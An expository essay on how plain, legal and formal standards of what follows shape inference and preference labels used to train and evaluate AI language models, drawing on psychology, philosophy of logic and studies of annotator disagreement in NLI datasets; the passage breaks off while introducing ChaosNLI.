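# Whose standard of what follows should ground preference and evaluation labels?

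## What does a label mean when it says that something follows?

Developers train and test AI language models partly on judgements about text. An annotator, either a person or a model used in place of one, reads an output and records a verdict, such as that one answer is better than another, that a summary is accurate, or that a step in a proof is sound. Many of these verdicts depend on whether a conclusion follows from something else, such as a document, an argument or the previous line of a calculation. To decide, the annotator needs a standard of inference, meaning a rule, stated or not, for what follows from what. Ordinary readers, lawyers and logicians use different standards, so they can disagree about whether one sentence follows from another and each be correct by their own.

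Take an invented company policy and a question about one employee:

> Premise: Employees who have signed the form may take a laptop home. Ana has not signed.
>
> Hypothesis: Ana may not take a laptop home.

An ordinary reader will probably say that this follows, because they hear the opening sentence as "only employees who have signed". This is the plain reading, meaning what an ordinary attentive reader takes to follow, using common knowledge. Holyoak and Cheng (1995), in *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View*, offer a psychological explanation. People interpret regulations of this kind through a "permission schema", a set of four linked rules. Two of these are that anyone who meets the precondition may take the action and that anyone who doesn't meet it must not. The company wrote down only the first, but a stated permission brings the whole set to mind, so readers tend to treat the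 precondition as necessary as well as sufficient, unless the context suggests another way to qualify.

A lawyer would first want to know whether staff need permission to remove company equipment when no rule covers the case, and whether naming one group who may take laptops excludes everyone else. On the legal reading, what follows from a text depends on the interpretive rules, defaults and purposes that lawyers apply to it, so Ana might or might not be allowed to take a laptop.

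A logician says no, because on the formal reading a conclusion follows only if it is true in every case in which the stated premises are true. Here the premises could be true and the conclusion false, for example if another clause lets managers take laptops without signing anything and Ana is a manager. In symbols, ∀x (S(x) → M(x)), "everyone who has signed may", and ¬S(Ana) do not together entail ¬M(Ana). Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent.

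The plain reading also changes with context. Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, showed 98 people videos in which a character, Mary, pressed three coloured buttons and heard the sound of each through headphones. Another character then asked Mary a question, and she always replied that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. Participants were asked whether the orange button also plays a dog barking, and could answer yes, no or can't tell. Hardly anyone said yes, and Evcen and colleagues excluded those answers. Of the remaining answers, 65% were "no" when Mary had been asked which button plays a dog sound, compared with 22% when she had been asked what the blue button would do and 29% when she had been asked what the buttons would do. If the same pattern holds for the laptop policy, the policy sentence counts more heavily against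 Ana as an answer to "Who may take a laptop home?" than as an answer to "What does signing the form get me?", but an annotator often sees the sentence without either question.

How easily people can think of other ways to reach the same result probably matters as well. In *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, Cariani and Rips ran similar comparisons with stories such as one about a student's test. There are many ways to do well on a test, and changing the question made no reliable difference. Readers took "if" to mean "only if" when the speaker said outright that there was no other way, or that the list was complete. Cariani and Rips suggest that permissions may make readers especially likely to read "if" this way, but they did not test any.

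### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Researchers call the task of labelling such pairs natural language inference, or NLI. The annotator gets a premise P and a hypothesis H and usually picks one of three labels. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, give the strict definitions from formal semantics, which speak of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be:

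- Entailment: H is true in every possible world in which P is true.
- Contradiction: there is no possible world in which P and H are both true.
- Neutral: neither of these holds, so P leaves H open.

Ana's case is neutral by these definitions, since one possible world where managers have a separate rule is enough to rule out entailment. Kalouli and colleagues add that the definitions are too strict for practical use, because people usually can't know what is true in all possible worlds.

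The Recognising Textual Entailment challenge (RTE), a contest for inference software that the research network PASCAL launched in the mid-2000s, used a looser test. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H when people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true", given a shared understanding of the language and ordinary background knowledge. The April 2005 definition, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*, refers only to what people would typically infer, although annotators already had guidelines to mark very probable inferences as true. By October 2005, PASCAL was using the "most likely true" wording to invite entries for a second round.

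In one example, the text reported a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues marked the pair true, though they grant that he could, in theory, have been badly wounded and died in 1994. By the same test Ana's case very likely counts as entailment, so the same pair of sentences gets different labels under the two definitions. Critics soon argued that the RTE definition was too loose. For SNLI and MNLI, which are later and much larger collections, crowdworkers judge whether one sentence is a "definitely true" or "definitely false" description of another. That sounds stricter, but lay readers still decide how much certainty "definitely" requires.

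The neutral label is also ambiguous, because annotators can choose it for two different reasons. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, separate "true neutral", where the annotator finds no strong reason for either of the other labels, from "conflicting neutral", where there are strong reasons for both. Their example of conflicting neutral is a caption about two people embracing. The two people face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one is hugging the other from behind.

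### Wording, background and certainty

Logicians are usually said to be stricter than ordinary readers, meaning that they are less willing to let an inference rest on unstated assumptions or mere likelihood. Nighojkar and colleagues object, fairly, that Kalouli and colleagues rely on the term "strictness" without defining it precisely. Two readers who label the same pair differently could disagree about what the words mean, what a reader may add to them, or how sure the conclusion has to be.

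What follows from a sentence depends on how the reader interprets its wording, even when the sentence contains a number. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, consider the sentence "Three representatives are needed". An expert who reads it in a legal context will most probably accept more than three. In casual conversation, the same expert is likely to hear "exactly three", which rules out a fourth. The expert is equally careful in both settings but takes the sentence to mean different things, much as the plain reader of the laptop policy takes "employees who have signed" to mean "only employees who have signed".

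Background is whatever a reader adds to the premise in order to reach the conclusion. Write B for the permitted background assumptions. The question then changes from whether P entails H to whether

P together with B entails H.

In the laptop case, a suitable B is "nobody may take a laptop home without signing". P does not entail that Ana may not take one home until B is added. B must be limited, because a reader who could add anything could add H itself, and then any H would follow from any P. Dagan and colleagues set their limit by example, letting annotators assume that a company has a CEO and that a CEO is an employee, but not that Yahoo bought Overture for 1.63 billion dollars.

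Much ordinary inference relies on B. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis randomly selected 150 pairs that RTE's creators had marked as entailments, and asked experts in logic or linguistics to look for missing premises. In their final compilation, 44 pairs held as they stood, 64 held only with an unstated premise, and 42 did not hold. One text reports that a skater's parents consented on August 8 to turning off his life support, and the hypothesis is that he died on August 8. A reader must add that the hospital turned the machine off the same day, and that turning it off always results in death. Another text describes Philip Morris as the group that makes Marlboro, and the hypothesis is that Philip Morris owns the brand. Two experts answered yes, if making a product implies owning the brand. The third answered no, because making a product does not imply that. All three noticed the same missing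 premise and disagreed only on whether a reader may supply it.

Certainty is a matter of where a reader sets the bar. Let t be a threshold and say that H follows when

Pr(H | P, B) ≥ t,

that is, when the probability of H, given the premise and the permitted background, is at least t. A threshold of 1 comes close to the formal reading. RTE's "most likely true" sets t well below 1 without giving a number. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that employees who have not signed have no other route to a laptop. With t at 0.8 they will label Ana's case entailment; with t at 0.95 they will label it neutral. If contradiction means a probability of 1 − t or less, raising t widens the neutral band from both ends. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, avoided fixing a threshold by giving raters a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely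 true". A slider takes t out of the label, but wording and background still shape where a rater puts it.

A label does not show what reasoning led an annotator to choose it. Kalouli and colleagues discuss the premise "The woman is cutting a tomato" with the hypothesis "The woman is slicing a tomato". A logician would call the pair neutral, since the woman might be cutting squares, but most people would probably call it an entailment. The dataset would record the same label whether they treated the two verbs as synonyms, assumed that people cut tomatoes into slices, or simply thought slicing likely enough.

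### Why strictness is not a single scale

Plain readers sometimes reject inferences that a logician accepts, so the formal standard is not just a stricter version of the plain one. From "all the students passed", a logician infers "some of the students passed", provided there were any students. Many plain readers object because they take "some" to mean "some but not all", which makes the conclusion false. Evcen and colleagues note that listeners interpret "some" this way when they think the speaker knows all the facts.

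People are also reluctant to accept "A, therefore A or B". It is valid in classical logic, yet in earlier experiments that asked whether the conclusion had to be true, people accepted it less often than other valid inferences. Cruz, Over and Oaksford (2017), in *The elusive oddness of or-introduction*, instead told 112 people how likely the premise was and asked how likely the conclusion could be. The average rating was 75% for "A, therefore A or B" and 78% for the uncontroversial "A and B, therefore A", a difference that was not statistically significant. Cruz and colleagues attribute the earlier reluctance to the norms of conversation: it is misleading to tell someone "A or B" when you know that A is true, but people stop worrying about misleading anyone when they consult their own beliefs. This is a problem for labelling, because the same kind of reader can judge one inference differently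 depending on whether they are asked if the conclusion follows or how likely it is.

What readers infer and what logically follows can differ in both directions. Korman, Mack and colleagues observe in *Defining Textual Entailment* that a reader told that most of the passengers in a crash survived will infer that some died. This does not logically follow, since "most survived" would still be true if everyone had. Conversely, a contradictory text logically entails any conclusion, so a text that both asserts and denies that Oswego is New York's capital entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas. No ordinary reader would draw that conclusion, or infer a difficult theorem just from reading the few axioms that entail it.

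Much of this pattern depends on which sentence the reader enriches. Reading "most" as "most but not all", or "who have signed" as "only those who have signed", strengthens the premise, so more follows from it. Reading "some" as "some but not all" strengthens the hypothesis, so it is harder to establish. The same reading habit therefore makes a person look lax on some items and fussy on others. Telling annotators to "be stricter" may shrink B or raise t, but it doesn't explain how to interpret the wording.

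### Where the judgement enters AI training

Suppose an AI assistant answers the question about Ana from the company policy. One candidate answer is no, because Ana has not signed. The other is that the policy does not settle the question, because it covers only people who have signed.

A preference label records which of two outputs an annotator judged better, but not why. An ordinary reader may well choose the flat "no" and find the cautious answer evasive. A logician chooses the cautious answer, because the flat "no" asserts something the premises leave open.

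Developers collect such labels in large numbers to train a reward model, which scores new outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. The annotators' judgement of what follows therefore reaches the language model indirectly, through these scores. If most annotators read plainly, answers that draw the plain conclusion will tend to score higher, and the scores don't record which standard the annotators used.

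An AI grader is a language model that scores outputs, usually against a rubric, the written criteria that developers give it. A rubric might require that "the policy must support every claim in the answer". "Support" could mean any of the three readings, so the rubric sets a standard of inference only if its author picks one. Otherwise, the choice is left to the grader. Developers can also use NLI directly. Nighojkar and colleagues mention fact verification and checking individual links in a model's chain of reasoning among the tasks that researchers have recast as NLI problems.

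### Measuring agreement

People who build labelled datasets commonly collect several judgements per item and take a majority vote or an average. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out that both methods presume a single true label underneath the individual answers. The usual check on the annotators is kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

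Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose a plain reader and a logician label the same 100 invented pairs:

| | Logician: follows | Logician: does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader: follows | 45 | 25 | 70 |
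| Plain reader: does not follow | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, they would both write "follows" on 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the pairs and "does not follow" on 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The 25 disagreements in the top row might be cases like Ana's, and the five in the row below might be like "all passed, so some passed".

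Nobody in this example made a mistake, but two careless annotators who shared one standard could also produce the same 0.40. Two careful plain readers could reach 1 even if a logician rejected a good part of what they had marked. Dagan and colleagues report roughly 80% agreement between their annotators, a kappa of 0.6, which they call moderate. They then discarded the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which removed disagreements caused by slips as well as those caused by different standards.

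## Is formal logic the right standard for judging inferences?

A logician who calls Ana's case neutral might go further and say that anyone who labels it entailment has made a mistake. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. Logic governs how people ought to reason.
2. A conclusion follows only when the premises guarantee it, whatever the subject.
3. Only one logic correctly describes that guarantee.
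4. The words on the page settle what the premises and the conclusion are.

Philosophers have disputed each of the four premises. If all four are true, a reader who disagrees with the logician is wrong, no matter how many other readers agree with them. The view appeals to anyone who needs labels, because a formally valid inference never leads from truth to falsehood, and a logician can check one without asking what the writer meant.

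### Logic and belief

The idea that logic governs reasoning is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Kant described logic as rules for how the understanding ought to proceed, and Frege classed it with ethics as a "normative science". Gilbert Harman broke with this tradition in *Change in View* (1986), where he took the principles of reasoning to be principles for revising beliefs and intentions, not principles of logic.

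Harman had set out much of this argument two years earlier, in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Logicians often state modus ponens as "from p and if p then q, infer q". Harman points out that the principle is about implication and doesn't mention belief. Sometimes a person who sees that their beliefs imply q should give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting q. Suppose a manager believes that everyone who has signed the form may take a laptop home, and that Ben has signed. These beliefs imply that Ben may take one. If the manager then learns that the company has barred Ben from using its equipment, the manager should stop believing that everyone who has signed may take a laptop home.

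Harman also worries that drawing every logical consequence of our beliefs would clutter our minds. "Ana has not signed" implies "Ana has not signed or the moon is made of cheese", and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Minds are finite, and Harman thinks it would be irrational to fill one's memory with as many of these consequences as possible. Still, he admitted feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning.

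John MacFarlane replied in an unpublished paper of 2004, *In What Sense (If Any) Is Logic Normative for Thought?*, that the connection exists but needs careful statement. He looked for "bridge principles", which lead from a fact about entailment to a claim about what someone ought to believe. One of them is:

If A and B entail C, then you ought not to believe both A and B while disbelieving C.

The "ought" applies to the whole combination of attitudes, so the manager can comply by dropping the belief about the policy. The principle also requires only that people not *disbelieve* C, so they can ignore the claim about the moon.

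The main difficulty comes from another of Harman's observations. A sensible person knows that they make mistakes, and so believes that at least one of their beliefs is false. Yet those beliefs, taken together, entail that all of them are true. If the principle is extended to many premises, this person violates it just by being modest. This happens because small doubts add up. If someone is 90% sure of each of two independent claims, they should be only 81% sure of both together. If the threshold t is 0.85, each claim meets it but their conjunction doesn't, even though the two claims entail the conjunction.

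A second objection is that bridge principles apply to more than logical inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who believes a thing is red ought to believe it is coloured, just as someone who believes "A and B" ought to believe A. The step from red to coloured depends on what the words mean, not on logical form, so a bridge principle gives an annotator no reason to reject it.

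How much this matters for labelling depends on what the annotator is judging. Steinberger (2018) argues in *Three ways in which logic might be normative* that the debate has conflated different kinds of assessment. Harman was concerned with directives for managing one's own beliefs, whereas an annotator assesses somebody else's reasoning. A logician can judge whether a step in a proof is valid without deciding what anyone should believe. But Harman's points apply directly when an annotator chooses the better of two answers, because a valid answer can be trivial or can draw an absurd conclusion from a premise that the writer should have questioned.

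In *Another way logic might be normative*, Evershed (2021) proposes starting from invalid arguments rather than valid ones, with principles that limit reasoning when a conclusion does not follow from its premises. Any such principle has to allow the many invalid inferences that people are right to make.

### Fields of argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought it wrong to fault everyday arguments for failing to guarantee their conclusions. One of his examples in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) is that Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. The argument relies on a general rule, which Toulmin calls a warrant, that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. The rule has exceptions, for instance if both of Harry's parents were foreign, and "presumably" allows for them.

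Anyone defending that warrant would cite the nationality statutes. A zoologist defending the step from "it is a whale" to "it is a mammal" would cite a system of classification. Someone arguing that Petersen, a Swede, is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic would need figures on religion in Sweden. Toulmin concluded that the criteria for a good argument vary by field, and that logicians had taken one unusual kind of argument as the model for all others.

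A logician can reply that only the premises vary. Harry's nationality follows formally once the reader adds the warrant and the fact that no exception applies, just as Ana's case became an entailment once the reader added B. This is correct, but adding premises can make any argument formally valid, including a bad one. Whether Harry's argument is good then depends on whether the added premise is acceptable, and the reader has to check the statutes to find out. A more damaging objection is that Toulmin doesn't clearly explain where one field ends and another begins, or how an outsider could criticise a whole field such as astrology, whose practitioners also have warrants and agree on many of them.

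### More than one correct logic

Even if a developer asks for the formal reading, that instruction is less definite than it sounds. Different logical systems suit different jobs, such as modelling electric circuits, but philosophers disagree over whether only one system correctly determines what follows from what. Beall and Restall (2005) hold that several do. Their definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is close to the formal reading's test of truth in every case, but they argue that "case" has more than one legitimate meaning. Taking cases to be the complete models of standard mathematical logic gives classical logic. Taking them to be stages, as in an inquiry where some questions are still open, gives intuitionistic logic, and taking them to be situations gives relevant logic.

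These logics disagree about particular inferences. A classical logician infers A from "it is not the case that A is false", but an intuitionist doesn't, because ruling out a refutation of A does not establish A. In classical logic, the contradictory text about Oswego also entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas, an inference that relevant logicians reject. According to Beall and Restall, neither side in such a dispute need be at fault.

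The encyclopedia's objection is that people use logic to reach true beliefs. Suppose two logics both preserve truth, but one allows every inference the other does and more. Someone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer the one that allows more, so the two are not equally good. The objection is harder to apply when neither logic contains the other. Hartry Field defends a more modest pluralism, in which people choose a logic by how well it serves their goals, and those goals often conflict without making any one logic the best.

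All three logics reject the inference that Ana may not take a laptop, so none of this helps a reader who accepts it. The choice of logic would matter to someone labelling a proof of A that derives a contradiction from not-A, because an intuitionist would not accept that proof.

### What the writer meant

For ordinary text, more depends on whether the words on the page settle what the premises are. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker conveys by saying it, and called the additional content an implicature. Suppose a teacher reports that some of the students passed. Following the account in *Reasoning with ‘Some’*, a listener can get from there to "not all" in four steps:

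1. The teacher could have said "all of the students passed", which would have been more informative.
2. Presumably she didn't say it because she does not believe it.
3. She probably knows whether all of them passed.
4. So she believes that not all of them did.

If the speaker were a passer-by, the third step would fail, and the listener could conclude only that the speaker doesn't know.

Suppose a teacher writes that some of the students passed, meaning that some but not all did. Her sentence as written does not entail that some students did not pass, but what she meant does. A logician who rejects the inference and a parent who accepts it can both be reasoning correctly, because they start from different premises.

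One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can take it back without contradiction. "Some of the students passed, in fact all of them did" is coherent, so "not all" isn't part of the literal meaning of "some". Similarly, the laptop policy could read "Employees who have signed may take a laptop home, and so may managers" without contradiction, so "only" was at most an implicature of the original sentence.

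Grice's account shows how both readers can be right, but it is hard to turn into a rule for annotators. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, note that Grice was somewhat vague about the role of context in implicatures like this one. The steps in his account also depend on what the speaker knew and wanted, and a company policy may have had several drafters who meant different things.

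Translating English into logic can be difficult even when speakers imply nothing beyond what they literally say. McGee (1985) imagines seeing what looks like a large fish in a distant net. He believes that if the animal is a fish, then if it has lungs, it's a lungfish. He also believes it is a fish. Modus ponens yields "if it has lungs, it's a lungfish". But lungfish are rare, and an animal with lungs in that net would more likely be a porpoise. McGee took this as a counterexample to modus ponens for English conditionals, though a defender of the rule can answer that the nested "if" does not have the form it appears to.

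### How people read "some"

Departures from formal logic don't seem to come only from poor reasoning, since adults sometimes depart from it more often than children do. In *When children are more logical than adults*, Noveck (2001) asked French speakers to judge sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks", which is true on the formal reading because all giraffes do. Katsos (2017) gives the groups as 31 eight-year-olds, 30 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. The eight-year-olds accepted such sentences 89% of the time, the ten-year-olds 85% and the adults 41%. The children were probably not better reasoners than the adults. More likely, the adults took "some" to mean "some but not all" and judged the sentences on that reading.

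Bott and Noveck measured how long people take to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" true or false. In one experiment, people were slower and less accurate when told to read "some" as "some but not all" than when told to read it as "some and possibly all". In another, participants given no instruction split between "true" and "false", and those who answered "false" took longest. When the researchers varied the time available, people answered "true" 72% of the time with 900 milliseconds to respond and 56% of the time with three seconds. Extra time made people more likely to depart from the formal reading of "some", so those who do are not simply answering in haste. Hardly anyone would say these sentences in conversation, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary documents.

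### A different standard or a lapse

Other departures from logic look much more like mistakes. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates four short prose passages each and asked whether a conclusion followed. The instructions were strict: assume that everything in the passage is true, and answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily follows. One valid argument started from the premises that no cigarettes are cheap and that some addictive things are, and concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. An invalid one drew the same conclusion after swapping the two groups in the premises, so that no addictive things were cheap but some cigarettes were. The second fails because, for all the premises say, every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. The students accepted the conclusions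 at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the students believed the conclusion, validity made no difference. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found the same bias in 157 participants, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

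Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss the possibility that people misunderstand what logical necessity means. If the students were using a looser standard, that might explain why someone accepts a conclusion that the premises merely allow. By itself it doesn't explain why the same group accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 8% of those with unbelievable ones, when the arguments had the same form. A reader could justify that pattern only by adding the conclusion itself to the background assumptions, which the instructions ruled out. Most of these answers are therefore errors by the standard the students were asked to apply.

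Without instructions of that kind, a researcher needs separate evidence of which standard a person holds. Skovgaard-Olsen, Kellen and colleagues (2019), in *Norm Conflicts and Conditionals*, devised a way to get it. They compared two norms for "if A, then C". On the suppositional view, people should imagine that A is true and judge how likely C would then be:

P(if A, then C) = P(C | A)

On the rival view, inferentialism, A must also be a reason for C, which requires A to make C more likely:

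P(C | A) − P(C | not A) > 0

The norms lead to different ratings when A is irrelevant. In one scenario, a boy called Scott comes in from the snow and takes a bath, and participants rated a sentence saying that if his friends are about his own age, he will turn on the warm water. He is likely to do that whatever age his friends are, so the suppositional norm gives the sentence a high rating, while an inferentialist rates it lower because his friends' age is irrelevant.

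Of 261 participants in the first experiment, 159 gave ratings that fitted the inferentialist norm, 52 gave ratings that fitted the suppositional norm, and 50 fitted neither. Participants then saw two fictional people, one following each norm, criticise each other's answers, and decided whose work deserved approval for payment. Of the 211 participants whose ratings fitted a norm, 157 sided with the person who shared their norm, one sided with the other person, and 53 showed no clear preference. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues treat taking a side as a commitment to that side's norm, on the principle that people are bound by the norms they use to criticise others.

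They could then check each person's ratings against that person's own norm, using the inference from "A and C" to "if A, then C". Someone who holds the suppositional norm should rate the conclusion at least as probable as the premise, because P(C | A) can never be lower than P(A and C). An inferentialist need not do so when A is irrelevant to C. Each group's ratings largely followed its own norm, so the apparent reasoning errors in earlier results were at least partly due to two groups interpreting "if" differently.

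A later experiment found a real inconsistency. About ten days after establishing their norms, 515 people judged whether a speaker who asserted "A and C" and denied "if A, then C" had said two things that could not both be true. Both groups mostly said no, and they rejected the inference about as often as the plainly invalid "A, therefore A and C". This is consistent for inferentialists judging the irrelevant cases, but it looks like an error for people who had committed to the suppositional norm. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues allow, however, that participants may have been judging whether the statements were reasonable to assert rather than whether they could both be true.

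Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a different test in their 1983 work on probability judgements. They called an answer a fallacy only if the person was disposed to agree, after an explanation, that they had made an avoidable conceptual mistake. The parent who heard "not all" in the teacher's report would probably not agree to that. The student who accepted the argument about cigarettes might well agree after seeing a counterexample.

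Neither check shows which norm is best. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues cite a warning from the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans against inferring what people ought to do from what they do. For example, paying in cash to avoid tax is common, but that doesn't make it legitimate. Similarly, finding that most annotators share the plain reading would not show that it is the right standard for a given set of labels.

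Developers could still use such checks to sort the disagreements in their own data. They might give an annotator several pairs that have the same form as the laptop policy and similar contexts, but different subject matter. An annotator who accepts all of them is probably reading "only" into the premise, while one who accepts just those whose conclusions they already believed is making the same mistake as Evans's students.

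## How much do people disagree about what follows from a text?

Researchers who build inference datasets must either tell annotators what counts as following from a text or leave it to their judgement. The argument over this began just after the first RTE challenge, when Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that the challenge's definition was too vague. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the three wanted the organisers to say how much world knowledge annotators may use and to mark different kinds of inference separately. Under this scheme, an annotator who accepted that Ana may not take a laptop home would also record that the conclusion depends on an implicature.

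Christopher Manning of Stanford answered in 2006 that the task should feel natural to people with no training, and that software should learn the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. A dissertation he supervised, *Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009), gives an example that a strict definition would exclude. The premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the hypothesis is that some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases. An ordinary person would probably accept this inference, although the airlines may not have reported the increases. Manning and his opponents did agree to call the task "inference" instead of "entailment", because it had moved so far from what logicians mean by entailment.

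### Trying to mark the difference

Crouch and colleagues had already devised a more detailed label for AQUAINT, a US government research programme. Garoufi (2007), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Applied Textual Entailment*, describes its three main parts: whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, whether the inference was strict or merely plausible, and whether it relied on knowledge of the language or of the world. Such a label records part of the annotator's standard as well as the verdict.

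In early 2006 a group at Stanford University, including Manning, relabelled the AQUAINT data with a simpler scheme. Annotators read a passage and a question, then gave the answer they would expect from a "normal reader". The choices were yes, likely (meaning extremely likely), unknown, unlikely and no. The group dropped the distinction between linguistic and world knowledge because too many cases were uncertain.

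In one passage, a couple celebrated their 25th anniversary on June 14, 2004. The question was whether they married on Flag Day, which is June 14. The answer was "likely", because people sometimes hold the party on a different day. According to the Stanford guidelines, the uncertainty in such cases is about what the writer meant by "celebrated", not about what happened.

Two people labelled each of the 356 questions independently. How well they agreed depended on which answers the group counted as the same:

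| Grouping of the answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All five kept separate | 70.5% | 0.61 |
| Yes and likely / everything else | 89.3% | 0.78 |
| Yes and likely / unknown / unlikely and no | 84.6% | 0.74 |
| Yes / likely, unknown and unlikely / no | 82.9% | 0.72 |

Of the 105 disagreements, 38 were between "yes" and "likely" and 29 between "likely" and "unknown", so people disagreed most about how much certainty to require. But kappa is almost the same when only certain conclusions count as following (the bottom row of the table) as when very likely ones also count (the row above). These annotators could apply a strict standard about as consistently as a loose one. They were colleagues working from shared guidelines, though, so the result may not hold for untrained crowdworkers.

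In X-PARADE, a later dataset of paired paragraphs in different languages, annotators marked whether each piece of information in one paragraph also appeared in the other, was new, or was new but could be inferred. Here too, they agreed less about what could be inferred.

Korman and colleagues later suggested a definition that draws on both sides of the dispute, in which a text entails a hypothesis when a typical human reader "would be justified in inferring" it. This keeps Manning's ordinary reader but replaces what the reader would conclude with what the reader has good reason to conclude. Someone still has to judge which inferences are justified, because counting annotators' answers can't settle that question.

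### What the large datasets told their annotators

The designs of SNLI and MNLI fit Manning's position. Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), crowdworkers received a caption from a collection of image descriptions and were asked to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels: a caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI's creators used a similar procedure, with premises from nine other sources of written and spoken American English.

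Neither set of instructions distinguishes implicature from entailment. A worker who thinks a woman at an altar is definitely getting married can write that as a true caption, and the pair enters the dataset as an entailment.

About a tenth of the pairs in SNLI have five labels, one from the pair's writer and four from other people as a check. All five matched on 58% of these pairs. On 7% the majority label differed from the writer's, and on 2% no label won a majority. Five labels are too few to show much about a pair that splits people three to two. The two people in the minority may have been careless, or any group of readers may divide in roughly the same way.

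### One opinion or several

To tell these possibilities apart, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MNLI and the second RTE challenge, and recruited 50 raters for each pair. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was if the premise was true. In one example from the instructions, the premise described a woman standing on a beach, and raters were told to put the slider far to the right for "she is outside", far to the left for "she is in her living room", and in the middle for "she has brown hair".

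After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each worker's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others do, and then compared two models of the ratings r for a given pair. If everyone shares one opinion and differs only through noise, the ratings should follow a single bell curve:

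r ~ N(μ, σ²)

Here μ is the shared opinion and σ is how widely people scatter around it. If there are several camps, the ratings should follow a mixture of bell curves, where w_k is the share of ratings in camp k:

r ~ Σ_k w_k N(μ_k, σ_k²)

If a question is hard and everyone is unsure, the ratings could form a single wide curve. Two separate peaks mean that people hold different opinions. To distinguish these cases, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings for each pair, used the rest to fit a single-curve model and a model that allows separate peaks, and checked which better predicted the ten.

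A single curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of them, the mixture model found a second group with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra groups usually improved the prediction of held-back ratings. Careless clicking would not produce this improvement, because it would not sort new raters into the same two groups. In one divided pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is always forceful, and in another, about whether someone who confesses to something must have done it.

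Raters using a slider don't need a threshold t, so the second camps are more likely to come from differences over wording or background than over how much certainty to require. Differences over certainty are still possible, since a strict rater might leave the slider in the middle for anything short of proof.

In a smaller study, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they saw more context, although one might expect the surrounding text to help them agree. They showed raters a pair of words, the same words inside a pair of sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, when raters saw only the words, they mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most leaned towards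 saying that it did not, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

Longer texts are also more tiring to read, and fatigue alone could raise the variance. Fatigue is less likely to split people into separate camps, and the evidence for such camps did grow between words and sentences. It did not grow significantly between sentences and paragraphs, so part of the extra variance at paragraph length may come from tired raters. Still, these results do not suggest that showing annotators more of a document will make them agree.

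A language model trained on single labels did not learn where people disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained Google's BERT on each dataset and found that the probabilities it gave to the three labels poorly matched the spread of human answers. For example, BERT gave nearly all its probability to one label for a pair that divided people, and split its probability between labels for another pair on which people agreed.

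### A hundred labels for each pair

In 2020 Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal released ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each example, collected from annotators who had passed several rounds of screening. Its SNLI and MNLI portions contain 3,113 sentence pairs, and only three of the five original annotators had agreed on each one.

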